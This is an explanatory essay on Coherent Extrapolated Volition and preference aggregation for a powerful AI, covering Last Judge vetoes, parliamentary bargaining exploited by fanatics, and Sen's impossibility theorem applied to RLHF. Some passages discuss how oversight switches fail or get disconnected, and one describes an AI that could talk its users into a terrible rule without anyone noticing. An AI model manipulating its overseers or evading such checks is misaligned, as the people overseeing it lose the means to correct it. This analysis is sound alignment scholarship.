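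LessWrong's page illustrates the same problem with ancient Greeks who build a CEV. If they inspect the result, they may reject a peaceful future because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle, but if they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. The page suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that the judge refused. That would keep them from using the judge's report to adjust the result, but also give the judge a strong reason to say yes.

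A single yes or no is also a poor way to protect one person. Suppose the judge sees a future without poverty, war or ageing, in which the AI has treated Ruth against her will. The judge can't ask for an exception for Ruth, so sparing her would mean rejecting the whole future for eight billion people.

Yudkowsky wrote that a judge's refusal would leave humanity no worse off. But he expected some careless programmer to build a lethal AI eventually, so each refusal would use up some of the time left before then. A judge who believed this might approve a future with many victims.

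After a refusal, the programmers could try a different design, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, but warned against sixteen. Choosing among three results gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

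The limit on refusals matters because people who can refuse often enough can steer the outcome. Suppose the programmers secretly want their own religion to triumph, and each design has a one-in-ten chance of producing that result. If they refuse every other result, they have a 27% chance of getting the one they want within three tries and an 81% chance within sixteen.

Some versions of the idea give the off switch to an extrapolated person, who could understand the predicted future better than any living judge. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Cederborg argues that such a judge might share the designers' mistakes. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is. They try to extrapolate Steve, but they start from something slightly different and produce a mind that knows it was never human. This mind can see that the AI's goal is terrible but feels it has no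 right to overrule a human project. Steve would be willing to overrule it, but he doesn't see what is wrong with the goal, so nobody uses the off switch.

The example is contrived, but a more ordinary version of the problem seems quite likely. Designers would probably use similar methods to extrapolate the judge and work out what humanity wants, so one error could affect both. Requiring the judge to approve of the method that produced it would make this worse, because that requirement would favour judges who can't see the method's flaws.

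Cederborg also imagines a sensible team whose judge keeps stopping the AI. The team fears that a rival is about to launch something worse, decides that the judge's switch is probably faulty, and disconnects it. Cederborg does not object to having a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a careful driver safer but is dangerous for a driver who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

### A veto for the people who built the AI

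LessWrong's page offers a more elaborate safeguard against what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. It supposes that 90% of people, even after proper extrapolation, would want to have rights themselves and to have artificial slaves they could hurt. The people who funded and built the AI would then have little reason to defer to that majority, because doing so would be unfair to the slaves and the builders could no longer tell themselves that the group was wiser than they were.

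The page suggests the following procedure.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out what humanity would do.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighting them by their contributions. They may accept or reject humanity's plan, but they may not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to.
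4. The contributors vote on the new plan. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

The AI also removes some tactical thoughts from the extrapolation. The contributors judge only whether humanity's plan is too horrible to allow, because they must not reject it just because they expect to like the fallback better. Ordinary people must not change their wishes to keep the contributors from rejecting the plan.

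The page defends leaving out the selfish parts as poetic justice, because a man who would ignore everyone else if he were in charge can't easily complain when others ignore that part of him. The fallback would probably protect the artificial slaves, provided the contributors cared about them. It would also have helped the 20% in Yudkowsky's example if most contributors belonged to that group. If most belonged to the 80%, they could approve the first plan, and the AI would never reach the fallback.

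The filter would do little for Ruth, because the wishes of people who want to treat her for her own good would pass it.

After a second rejection, the builders would rethink or follow a course they had agreed on beforehand. The procedure does not itself end by dividing the world's resources. The builders could agree on equal shares for everyone, but a commenter on the page doubts that this would settle much. He says that if he became dictator tomorrow and wanted not to be a jerk, people would justifiably object whether he redistributed everything equally or left everything as it is.

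### Bargaining in an imaginary parliament

An AI could let people bargain instead of weighing strength of feeling directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested something similar for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates whose theory puts great weight on one issue can give way on others to get what they want there.

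Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed this idea in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021). They preferred *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

Yudkowsky suggested using a parliament of delegates who represent people for CEV, a version Cederborg calls Parliamentarian CEV. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg assumes that each delegate knows exactly what their person would want. The delegates hold a single vote on which AI should take over, because separate votes on separate questions could leave the AI preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

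The delegates must negotiate and vote as if a lottery would settle the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. If the delegates can't reach a deal, each votes for their own person's favourite future, so they must treat a failure to agree as if the AI would pick one person at random and make that person dictator.

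In a straight vote, a united 51% can ignore the other 49%. Requiring the majority to act as though they might lose is meant to protect the minority, because the majority will then offer the minority something in return for their support.

But it also rewards anyone who wants to hurt people. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested a case with five people, one of them a sadist. Suppose the other four want to share a cake and the sadist would rather beat them. The numbers below are invented, and zero stands for an ordinary day without cake or beatings.

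| Plan | Value to each of the four | Value to the sadist |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 |
| Mild beating | −2 | 6 |
| Severe beating | −20 | 10 |
| No deal: 4/5 chance of cake, 1/5 chance of severe beating | −3.2 | 2 |

Without a deal, four delegates would vote for cake and one for the severe beating, so cake would win a real count. But the delegates must act as if the severe beating had a one-in-five chance, which makes the no-deal vote worth −3.2 to each of the four. A guaranteed mild beating is worth −2 to them and suits the sadist too. All five delegates therefore vote for it, and four people are beaten even though the severe beating could not have won.

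The delegates might negotiate something milder. The sadist's delegate gains from any guaranteed plan worth more than 2, and the other four gain from any plan better than −3.2. Where they settle in that range depends on how well each side bargains. But if the sadist had wanted something worth −200 to his victims, the no-deal vote would be worth −39.2 to them, and they would accept a much worse beating to avoid it. Cederborg writes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more power they get.

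Cederborg's own example has a tiny group of fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. They are not bluffing to get a better deal. The other delegates agree to a lesser punishment. It can be as terrible as anyone can imagine, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. Cederborg suggests that for each heretic, the AI might create 10¹⁵ minds that the heretic would care about deeply and torture them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

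### How many fanatics would it take?

Yudkowsky accepted the objection. In a note added to LessWrong's page in 2023, he imagined that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person and hell is worth −100, the no-deal lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so ordinary people's delegates would give the 1% the entire future to avoid the lottery. He concluded that nobody should use this lottery as the starting point for negotiation.

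He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build CEV. He thought humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it anyway, even with a long time to think.

A smaller group needs a worse threat. If a share *f* of the population are fanatics and their hell is *H* times as bad as a good future is good, everyone else would rather give up the whole future once *H* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*. Eight fanatics among eight billion people would need a hell about a billion times as bad as a good future is good. Cederborg's argument for a tiny group therefore works only if there is no limit, or an extremely high one, to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If nothing could be more than a million times as bad as a good future is good, it would take about 8,000 fanatics to claim everything, which is still only one person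 in a million.

Cederborg says that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, which is true counting from Bostrom's post, but Yudkowsky suggested using the parliament for CEV only in 2016. The flaw may have been hard to see because the parliament works well for its original purpose of weighing moral theories. Moral theories rarely call for hurting one another, but among billions of people, some certainly want others to suffer.

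Dropping the imaginary lottery would take away the fanatics' advantage. But a united majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

Another repair would keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for plans that make nobody worse off. That rules out hell, but it also rules out nearly everything else, because with billions of people, somebody will object to any change. Cederborg argues that every possible action, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off, so the delegates would have no plans to vote on. Even if doing nothing is the baseline and so counts as making nobody worse off, the AI could not end ageing if one fanatic wanted his neighbours to die.

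### Taking other people's wishes about Steve out of the count

Cederborg would give everyone whose wishes the AI consults the protection he proposed for Steve. Other people's wishes about a person would count only if those wishes were benevolent or the person approved of them. The fanatics could still want to torture Steve, but their delegates couldn't vote for it, so Steve's delegate wouldn't have to make concessions to prevent it. In the five-person case, the sadist's wish to beat the others wouldn't count, and the others would eat their cake.

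Cederborg's proposal counts as a Bill of Rights by Yudkowsky's 2004 standards, though it contains only one rule. It lets the designers decide in advance that the group may not act on malice, even if most of humanity would want it to after full reflection. Cederborg admits that a man who hates everyone would see no reason to adopt this rule. Most people have good reason to adopt it, since they can't know in advance whom the fanatics will target.

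The designers could still get the wording wrong. An inquisitor who wants to burn a heretic to save his soul is concerned for the heretic's well-being, as he sees it. Better information might correct his belief, but then the extrapolation, not the rule, would be protecting the heretic. The designers also have to define when a preference is *about* someone. A man may want to live in a world where nobody reaches 120 without ever having heard of Ruth's neighbour. If the AI counts his wish, he can help to ban the treatment. If it ignores all such wishes, people can agree on very few common rules.

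The remedy also fails to protect the victims in Yudkowsky's 80/20 case, because it covers only the people the AI consults at the start, and those victims have not been created yet. Someone who wants to create new minds and torture them has no preference about Steve, but can still use the imaginary lottery to demand concessions from him if the torture would horrify him. Cederborg describes the protection as necessary but not sufficient.

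Cederborg treats the bargaining problem as further evidence that any *Group AI*, an AI that does what a group wants, is dangerous to an ordinary person. The examples don't quite establish this. A person can be safe without influence, as a foreigner with no vote may be safe in a country whose constitution forbids torture. A Group AI that needed 99% agreement before doing anything to a person against her will would also stop the fanatics and the 51%. But that threshold would be another protection that the designers wrote, and Ruth would have to hope they had set it high enough.

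The reviewer who proposed the cake example praised Cederborg for finding a specific flaw, but did not expect a real superintelligence to have goals nearly as tidy as those of an imaginary parliament. The flaw might then take a form that is much harder to recognise.

A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* questioned whether anyone would build such an AI. The commenter argued that the first powerful AIs are more likely to follow instructions, and that their builders would rather have the AIs serve the builders' own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that an obedient AI could be followed by one that acts for humanity as a whole. LessWrong's page recommends starting with a limited AI and leaving CEV for later. Somebody would still have to choose the later AI's rule for combining people's wishes.

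The obedient AI could help with that choice by warning its users that they would hate the result of the rule they had picked, even if it didn't know which rule was right. Cederborg accepts that this might be useful but thinks nobody should count on it. If the AI had a slightly wrong idea of what it means to explain something, it could talk its users into a terrible rule without anyone noticing, including the AI itself.

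## Can individual rights and unanimous group preference conflict?

Following unanimous wishes can conflict with letting people run their own lives. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), a paper in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The conflict could arise even with an AI that acted only on wishes everyone shared, a rule that might seem safe from both fanatics and narrow majorities because a single dissenter could stop the AI.

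Sen started from a common complaint about majority rule, that it can override people's choices about their own lives. If you want pink walls, you should be able to have them even if most people would prefer them white. Sen asked only that at least two people each have the final say over one private matter. He showed that no rule for making collective choices can guarantee even this and also respect every unanimous preference, whatever people want.

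### The prude and the book

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The prude** | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| **The lewd man** | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

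The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book.

1. The prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads".
2. The lewd man decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He wants to read it, so "the lewd man reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
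3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so "the prude reads" ranks above "the lewd man reads".

These rankings form a cycle. If the lewd man gets the book, both men would rather the prude had it. Giving it to the prude forces him to read something he has a right to refuse, and giving it to nobody denies the lewd man his right to read it.

The prude shares the unanimous preference in step 3 because, although he doesn't want to read the book, he wants even more to keep it from the lewd man. An AI that made him read it could truthfully tell him that it was following a preference he held.

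*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two men's choices are not independent, because at most one of them can read the book. Private matters usually are independent, as when two people paint their own bathrooms. But the conflict can arise even when choices are independent. Suppose there is a dose of the life-extending treatment for Ruth and another for her neighbour. Ruth doesn't want hers, but she disapproves of long lives so strongly that she would take it to keep him from taking his. He wants his dose, but he is such an enthusiast that he would give it up to see Ruth take hers.

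| Rank | Ruth | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither takes it | Both take it |
| 2 | Only Ruth takes it | Only Ruth takes it |
| 3 | Only the neighbour takes it | Only the neighbour takes it |
| 4 | Both take it | Neither takes it |

Ruth would rather not take her dose, and her neighbour would rather take his, regardless of what the other does. If each decides alone, only the neighbour takes a dose. But they both prefer the outcome in which only Ruth takes one. To bring that about, an AI would have to give Ruth a dose she refuses and deny her neighbour the one he asks for.

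### The theorem in symbols

Write *x* P*ᵢ* *y* for "person *i* prefers *x* to *y*", and *x* P *y* for "society ranks *x* above *y*". A rule takes in everyone's rankings and produces a social ranking that has a best option. Sen's theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Pareto:** if *x* P*ᵢ* *y* for every person *i*, then *x* P *y*. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto.
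- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of options. Person *i* is decisive over *x* and *y* if *x* P*ᵢ* *y* guarantees *x* P *y*, and *y* P*ᵢ* *x* guarantees *y* P *x*, whatever anyone else wants.

To prove it, let person 1 be decisive over *x* and *y*, and person 2 over *z* and *w*. Since the rule must work for any rankings, we can choose awkward ones. Person 1 ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst. Person 2 ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Everyone else prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. Then:

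- *x* P *y*, because person 1 decides.
- *y* P *z*, because everyone agrees.
- *z* P *w*, because person 2 decides.
- *w* P *x*, because everyone agrees.

Every option now has another ranked above it, so there is no best one. If the two pairs share an option, three options are enough to form a circle, as in the book example. If the pairs are identical, the two people only have to disagree about that pair to create a conflict.

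Weakening the rights doesn't help much. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides on Sen's paper, states a version in which each person has the final say in only one direction. If Ruth had a right to refuse treatment but not to demand it, and her neighbour had a right to accept it but not to refuse it, their preferences would still produce a circle.

By the theorem, any rule that promises to respect both individual rights and unanimous preferences will fail for some combination of preferences, though the two do not conflict in every society. If Ruth and her neighbour each cared only about their own treatment, an AI could let them both choose and nobody would prefer another result. The conflict comes from preferences about how other people live. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls these preferences *nosy*, and many philosophers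 call them *external preferences*. Econlib remarks that they are common in a free society.

### Trading rights away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive a right when using it would lead to an outcome they like less. If the prude refuses the book, the lewd man will use his own right to read it, and the prude likes that even less than reading it himself. So the prude waives his right to refuse and reads the book, which both men prefer to the lewd man reading it. Gibbard proved that rights that can be waived in this way never conflict with unanimous preference.

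But his rule derives the waiver from the prude's preferences and doesn't require the prude's consent. The prude might hate the thought of the lewd man enjoying the book and still insist that this gives no one a reason to make him read it himself. If a right disappears whenever a calculation shows that its owner would do better without it, it gives the owner little protection against whoever does the calculating.

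The two men could instead sign a real contract, in which the prude promises to read the book and the lewd man promises to leave it alone. This respects their choices, but the prude has a reason to cheat, because once the lewd man has given up the book, he would rather leave it unread himself. Sen later objected that enforcing such a contract would mean checking whether the prude was really reading at home. A powerful AI could check easily, but people who value privacy may think this makes things worse.

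A similar contract between Ruth and her neighbour would allow the AI to treat her even if she changed her mind on the day. Some rights may be too important to trade away like this. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), which studies markets in a world with very capable AI, calls an autonomy right *non-fungible* if no amount of goods would exactly compensate its owner for losing it. If Ruth's right to refuse is like this, nobody can buy it from her with money or a bigger house. But her neighbour is offering to go untreated himself, not offering her goods, and Ruth might accept that even if she would refuse any sum of money.

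### Limits on choice and permitted acts

Nozick thought Sen was wrong to use rights to rank outcomes. In his view, rights let each person fix certain features of the world, and any collective choice must be made among the possibilities that remain. In Sen's example, the prude decides not to read the book and the lewd man decides to read it, which leaves the group nothing to decide.

This removes the circle by giving up the guarantee that the group will always get what everyone prefers. Both men would still prefer that the prude have the book, but they have to arrange that themselves. Under this approach, Ruth's refusal would limit an AI's options as a Bill of Rights would. The designers would have to specify which features of the world each person may decide, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to get this wrong.

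The economists Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that a right is permission to act, and that it gives no one power over how society ranks outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ. Suppose also that each has the final say over how society ranks any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. If both shirts are white, society must rank it better for Ben to change his to blue. It must then rank it better for Ann to change hers to blue, then for Ben to change his back to white, and then for Ann to change hers back too. These changes lead back to two white shirts, so the rankings form a cycle even without a rule that society must follow unanimous preferences.

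In real life, Ann and Ben get dressed in their own homes, and one of them is disappointed when they meet, but nobody has violated anyone's rights. Each was free to wear either shirt, but neither had a right to a particular combination. James Buchanan, another economist, made the related objection that no individual can have a right to choose a whole state of society, because that would leave nothing for anyone else to choose. His exchange with Sen appeared in 1996, and *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) places it in the second of two main debates about Sen's theorem.

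Treating rights as permitted acts fits ordinary thinking better than Sen's definition does, but it doesn't guarantee that people will like the result. Ruth and her neighbour could each make a permitted choice and end up with an outcome they both rank third. The approach also doesn't specify which acts should be permitted, so a society could respect every permission it grants while permitting nobody to read novels.

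### Leaving nosy wishes out of the count

Another possibility is to follow unanimous wishes but ignore what people want for one another. Ronald Dworkin called these wishes external preferences and argued that counting them gives some people more than their fair share of influence. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre, and many people who don't swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. But each admirer also has only one vote, so it is less clear why that vote should count for nothing.

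In the book example, ignoring external preferences removes the conflict. The prude then wants only to avoid reading the book, and the lewd man wants only to read it. Nobody now prefers that the prude read it, so the lewd man gets the book and there is no circle.

The economist John Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower filter, which would exclude malicious preferences such as sadism and envy. He thought that goodwill towards others gives people a reason to count one another's wishes, so it makes no sense to count ill will. This filter would exclude the preferences of Cederborg's fanatics. It might not settle the case of the book, because the prude may sincerely believe that the lewd man is ruining his own character, and the lewd man may think that reading the book would do the prude good.

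Ignoring all external preferences, meaning wishes about how others live, would solve that, but it would also ignore kind wishes. In Yudkowsky's 80/20 case, it would exclude what the kind 20% want for others, and they are the only defenders of minds that don't exist yet. Stanford's examples of nosiness include caring that others receive fair treatment and not wanting strangers to see bomb-making instructions.

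The chapter later distinguishes nosiness, caring about other people's choices for one's own sake, from paternalism, overriding their choices for their sake. A filter for nosiness in this narrower sense would have the same gap as Cederborg's rule, because it would let through people who want to treat Ruth for her own good.

A designer could instead look at whether an act affects anyone else's welfare, which Mill's view also suggests. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) restates his principle roughly as allowing a group to make a change its members prefer if the change doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone outside the group. Outsiders' dislike of the change isn't enough to block it. The lewd man may therefore read the book as long as the prude merely disapproves.

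This is an attractive test of what people may do, but an AI can't use it to choose an outcome. Suppose that, in the book example, nobody's disapproval affects their own welfare. The lewd man may pick up the book, the two men may then agree to give it to the prude, and the prude may put it down. Each change passes the test, but nobody is reading the book, just as at the start.

In his reply to critics, Sen (1971) also considered limiting rights to choices that nobody else minds. He observed that such a right can't conflict with unanimity, because it applies only when nobody objects. Ruth doesn't need protection in those cases. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a more sophisticated result of this kind. Under certain conditions, a rule can let each person decide between options that leave everyone else equally well off in their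 own eyes, and can also respect unanimous preferences between outcomes that are certain. But if Ruth's refusal upsets even one stranger, this right no longer covers it.

### The theorem in AI alignment

Sen's theorem is relevant to how developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that under ideal conditions a common version of this method ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that, in its simplest form, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

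Suppose the prude and the lewd man are the voters. "The prude reads" gets one point from the prude and two from the lewd man, totaling three. "Nobody reads" gets two points, and "the lewd man reads" gets one. The Borda count therefore gives the book to the prude. This result matches the two men's shared preference, but the count gives the lewd man's opinion about what the prude should read the same weight as the prude's own. To protect the prude, a developer would have to add a rule about who is entitled to make each choice.

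*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to this training method. In its example, two people rate three statements a model could make about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. The first rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". The second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". These rankings don't produce the inconsistency that Mishra says follows from respecting both raters, because the model could say "not fascist" and there is no alternative that both raters prefer. To get Sen's circle, the second rater would have to like "fascist" best and "complicated" least, which would be odd for someone who wants to deny that the party is fascist.

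Even with different rankings, it isn't clear that either rater should have the final say over what a model tells everybody. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes that Sen's condition makes sense for personal matters such as the colour of one's wallpaper. For a public matter such as state surveillance, it would require at least two people to have dictatorial power over some part of the policy. A single public statement about a political party is closer to a public matter than a personal one.

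Mishra concludes that a model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from Sen's theorem, which shows only that some combinations of preferences bring individual rights into conflict with unanimous preference. He recommends building models for particular groups of users. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes similar recent work by other researchers, which lets different stakeholders set their own targets instead of combining their views into one.

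A model that answers each user separately can give the prude and the lewd man different reading lists. This works as long as neither cares what the other's model recommends, but people often do care. Halpern and colleagues note that tailoring a model to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing beliefs, and that some researchers want to limit tailoring for this reason. Such limits may be wise, but they rest on a preference about what other people's models show them.

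*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists preferences about other people's conduct among the problems with building an AI that simply serves the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests treating expressed preferences as information about what matters rather than as what matters in itself. An AI could then learn from the prude's ranking that he is distressed by the lewd man's reading, without concluding that his distress should decide who gets the book. But the AI would need another standard for how much the distress counts, and people disagree about that too.

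### Would better information remove the conflict?

Sen's proof does not depend on where people's rankings come from. An AI that replaced everyone's present wishes with extrapolated ones would still have to combine the resulting rankings. Extrapolation avoids the conflict only if better-informed people would no longer have the kinds of external preferences that cause it.

Some preferences about how other people live would disappear if the worries behind them were resolved. If the prude thinks the novel turns its readers into adulterers, he may stop caring whether the lewd man reads it once he learns that it doesn't. Ruth may object to her neighbour's treatment because she thinks long lives leave no room for children, and she might drop her objection if an AI could build homes throughout the Solar System.

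But learning more can make people care about things they used to ignore. Someone who finds out how farm animals live may start to mind what other people eat. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people also grow up together, which might make them more tolerant or more involved in one another's lives. Ruth's neighbour might come to love her and find it unbearable that she is going to die. The theorem gives no reason to expect information to make people less nosy. If extrapolation makes people kinder, they may well care more about how others live.

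If the external preferences remain, CEV could give up individual choice, while an individual dynamic would give up a unanimous preference. Suppose that, after extrapolation, Ruth and her neighbour still have the rankings in the table and nobody else cares about their treatment. Both prefer that only Ruth take the treatment to only her neighbour taking it, which is about as much coherence on that comparison as Yudkowsky could require. CEV begins with no protected choices, so it could act on this agreement and treat only Ruth. An individual dynamic would leave her untreated, although both she and her neighbour would prefer that only she be treated.

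One compromise is to require unanimity only for choosing the rules. Everyone's extrapolated volitions might agree on a rule that people should decide about their own bodies, and the AI could enforce it even when everyone affected would prefer a different outcome in a particular case. Yudkowsky's hope for a few universal background rules is similar. But the prude may reject such rules if he cares enough about what other people read.

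An AI that weighs how strongly people feel need not ignore all external preferences. Sen's proof uses only how people rank the options, so it does not distinguish a faint preference about someone else's wallpaper from a strong wish to keep one's own. An AI that measured strength could let Ruth's strong wish outweigh a few mild objections. But if eight billion strangers objected, their combined objections would outweigh her wish eight to one even if each were only a billionth as strong.

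Sen suggested that the best guarantee of liberty might be for people to develop values that respect one another's personal choices, whatever rule society uses to combine preferences. Extrapolation might produce people with such values. But many philosophers think that freedom shouldn't depend on other people's goodwill. On the *republican* account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Ruth is in the same position if an AI leaves her alone only because it predicts that better-informed people won't mind her refusal. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that republican freedom faces a version of Sen's conflict too, and that republicans can't easily escape it by assuming that people's preferences will be suitable.

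## Does a predicted choice count as having a say?

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that Ruth would refuse a treatment if asked, and so never offers it. She gets the outcome she would have chosen, but she hasn't refused anything. Inheritance law makes a similar distinction. A son may know for certain that his mother meant to leave him her house, but if she died without signing a will, a court will usually not give it to him for that reason alone.

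An AI can correctly predict what people would decide even if they never make the decision. Yudkowsky described his proposal in a way that makes it easy to confuse such a prediction with an actual decision.

### An AI that stands in for humanity

Michael Roy Ames, a contributor to the SL4 list, described humanity's collective volition as data that an AI would use to find out what people want. Yudkowsky corrected him in June 2004, writing that the AI should approximate what extrapolated humankind would decide.

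Yudkowsky wanted to avoid an AI that satisfies people's wishes by changing those wishes. Such an AI could alter Ruth so that she wanted only a warm room, and then give her one. An AI that approximates humanity's decisions has no reason to do this unless humanity would decide to be altered.

A list of wants also leaves out part of how people decide. Someone looking for a flat may hold out for the best one or take the first decent one, and you can't tell which from her list. As Yudkowsky pointed out, theorists using the original mathematics of expected utility infer a person's wants from her decisions. This works only if her decisions are consistent, and human decisions often aren't.

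He concluded that if the AI works correctly, its existence is "transparent", and switching it on just carries out an approximation of humanity's own decision. Nobody would then be ruling over humanity. But an approximation can match a decision exactly without being that decision. A pollster who correctly forecasts every seat in a parliament has not held an election, and few people would cancel the election because his forecasts were good. Voters can change their minds during a campaign. They can also show that the pollster is wrong, which they couldn't do if his forecast were the only record of their opinion.

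Yudkowsky could reply that a good enough forecast would include the campaign and everyone's second thoughts, and could even include people's dislike of forecasts. In his 2004 paper, he imagined that the AI learns to predict people and then predicts that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. The attempt would then stop harmlessly. This is a good answer if most people object, but it doesn't help Ruth if she objects and most people don't. The AI also has to predict her to find out that she objects.

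### What Yudkowsky left for people to do

Yudkowsky meant prediction to replace voting only temporarily. He hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" until direct votes could take over. He liked that this needed no special rule or handover date, because people's own choices would match the predicted ones once they knew enough. Fred, for example, would ask for the box he wants once he could see into both.

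The AI would still control how quickly this happened, because it would measure the gap between people's votes and their volitions. Suppose 70% of people vote to keep ageing, but the AI calculates that most of them would vote to end it if they understood the question better. Even if the voters think they understood it, the AI would treat their vote as a sign that they weren't ready to vote, and they would have no other way to prove that they were. Existing democracies avoid this problem by giving people the vote at a fixed age, however badly they use it.

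People would also remain free to disagree with the AI. When Philip Sutton asked what would happen if someone did, Yudkowsky answered that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would not have to change his opinions to match it. He said the extrapolation might be wrong, or his own extrapolated volition might also be in the minority. He added that he needed to make his own decisions so that he could one day grow up and vote.

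But Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because he thought they should invent their own philosophies. If they got used to asking their volitions for answers, the AI might eventually look for their own way of reaching an answer and find that their only way was to ask it. The worry is reasonable, but the AI's silence makes disagreement much less useful. Ruth could disagree with a rule that ended ageing, but she couldn't find out what mistake the AI thought she was making, so she couldn't show that she hadn't made it. Yudkowsky did want any background rules to be few and easy to learn, so she could find out what the rules were, but not why humanity would have chosen them.

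The most important limit he suggested was on how much the AI should do. He guessed that people would want it to "apply emergency first aid to human civilization" and leave the rest of humanity's work, and its future, to humanity. People already accept predicted consent in first aid. A paramedic treats an unconscious stranger because she can't ask him and nearly everyone in his position would want help. She doesn't claim that he decided anything, and she stops if he wakes up and tells her to.

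Ruth is awake, so by this comparison the AI should ask her. But more than 150,000 people die every day, most of them from causes linked to ageing, and someone could easily call that an emergency. The limit was also only Yudkowsky's guess about what humanity's volition would choose. He did not propose writing it into the AI's starting code.

Samantha Atkins worried that such an AI would be an alien gift that fixed what humanity could not fix itself. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and their donors were human and intended the fixing, so humanity would be solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level". He admitted that responsibility for particular choices would be hard to trace before direct voting began, because perhaps no human had ever intended them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that humanity decided. When a parliament bans a drug, constituents can remove the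 members who voted for the ban, but if a CEV bans it, there may be no one who intended the ban and could be held responsible.

### Predicting a population without predicting Ruth

An AI that modelled each person in enough detail might accidentally create a conscious copy of them. If the AI had to use cruder models to avoid this, it might predict individuals badly. Yudkowsky doubted that even a superintelligence could foresee that a particular person would walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now. He thought a population might be much easier to predict. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show 78% to 82% of people agreeing on some proposal, and that might be enough to act on.

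An opinion poll could reach the same precision by asking about 2,700 people chosen at random, or one person in every three million. Present opinions are easier to measure than extrapolated ones, but in both cases a confident estimate for humanity requires very little information about any particular person. If 80% agree, 1.6 billion people do not. The AI wouldn't need to know whether Ruth was one of them, and it would do the same thing either way.

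Yudkowsky accepted that a solution good enough for the "statistical aggregate" of humanity might not be the best decision of any individual, or even the one that a real, grown-up humanity would vote for. He would have liked to know that his own choices played some part, because that would give him a sense of participation, but he guessed that the method could work without it.

Ruth's single vote in a national election would almost never change the result either, but officials count it, and she can try to persuade other people before she casts it. Under the statistical method, she might not know what would count as persuasion. Yudkowsky didn't want to understand his own part in the extrapolation well enough to be tempted to manipulate it. Such ignorance would stop people from campaigning as well as from gaming the result.

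Statistics are even less useful to an AI that lets each person govern their own life. It may have data showing that 80% of healthy 70-year-old women would accept the treatment after learning more about it. That is a reason to tell Ruth more about the treatment, but she still has to decide for herself.

### Hibbard and the consent of the governed

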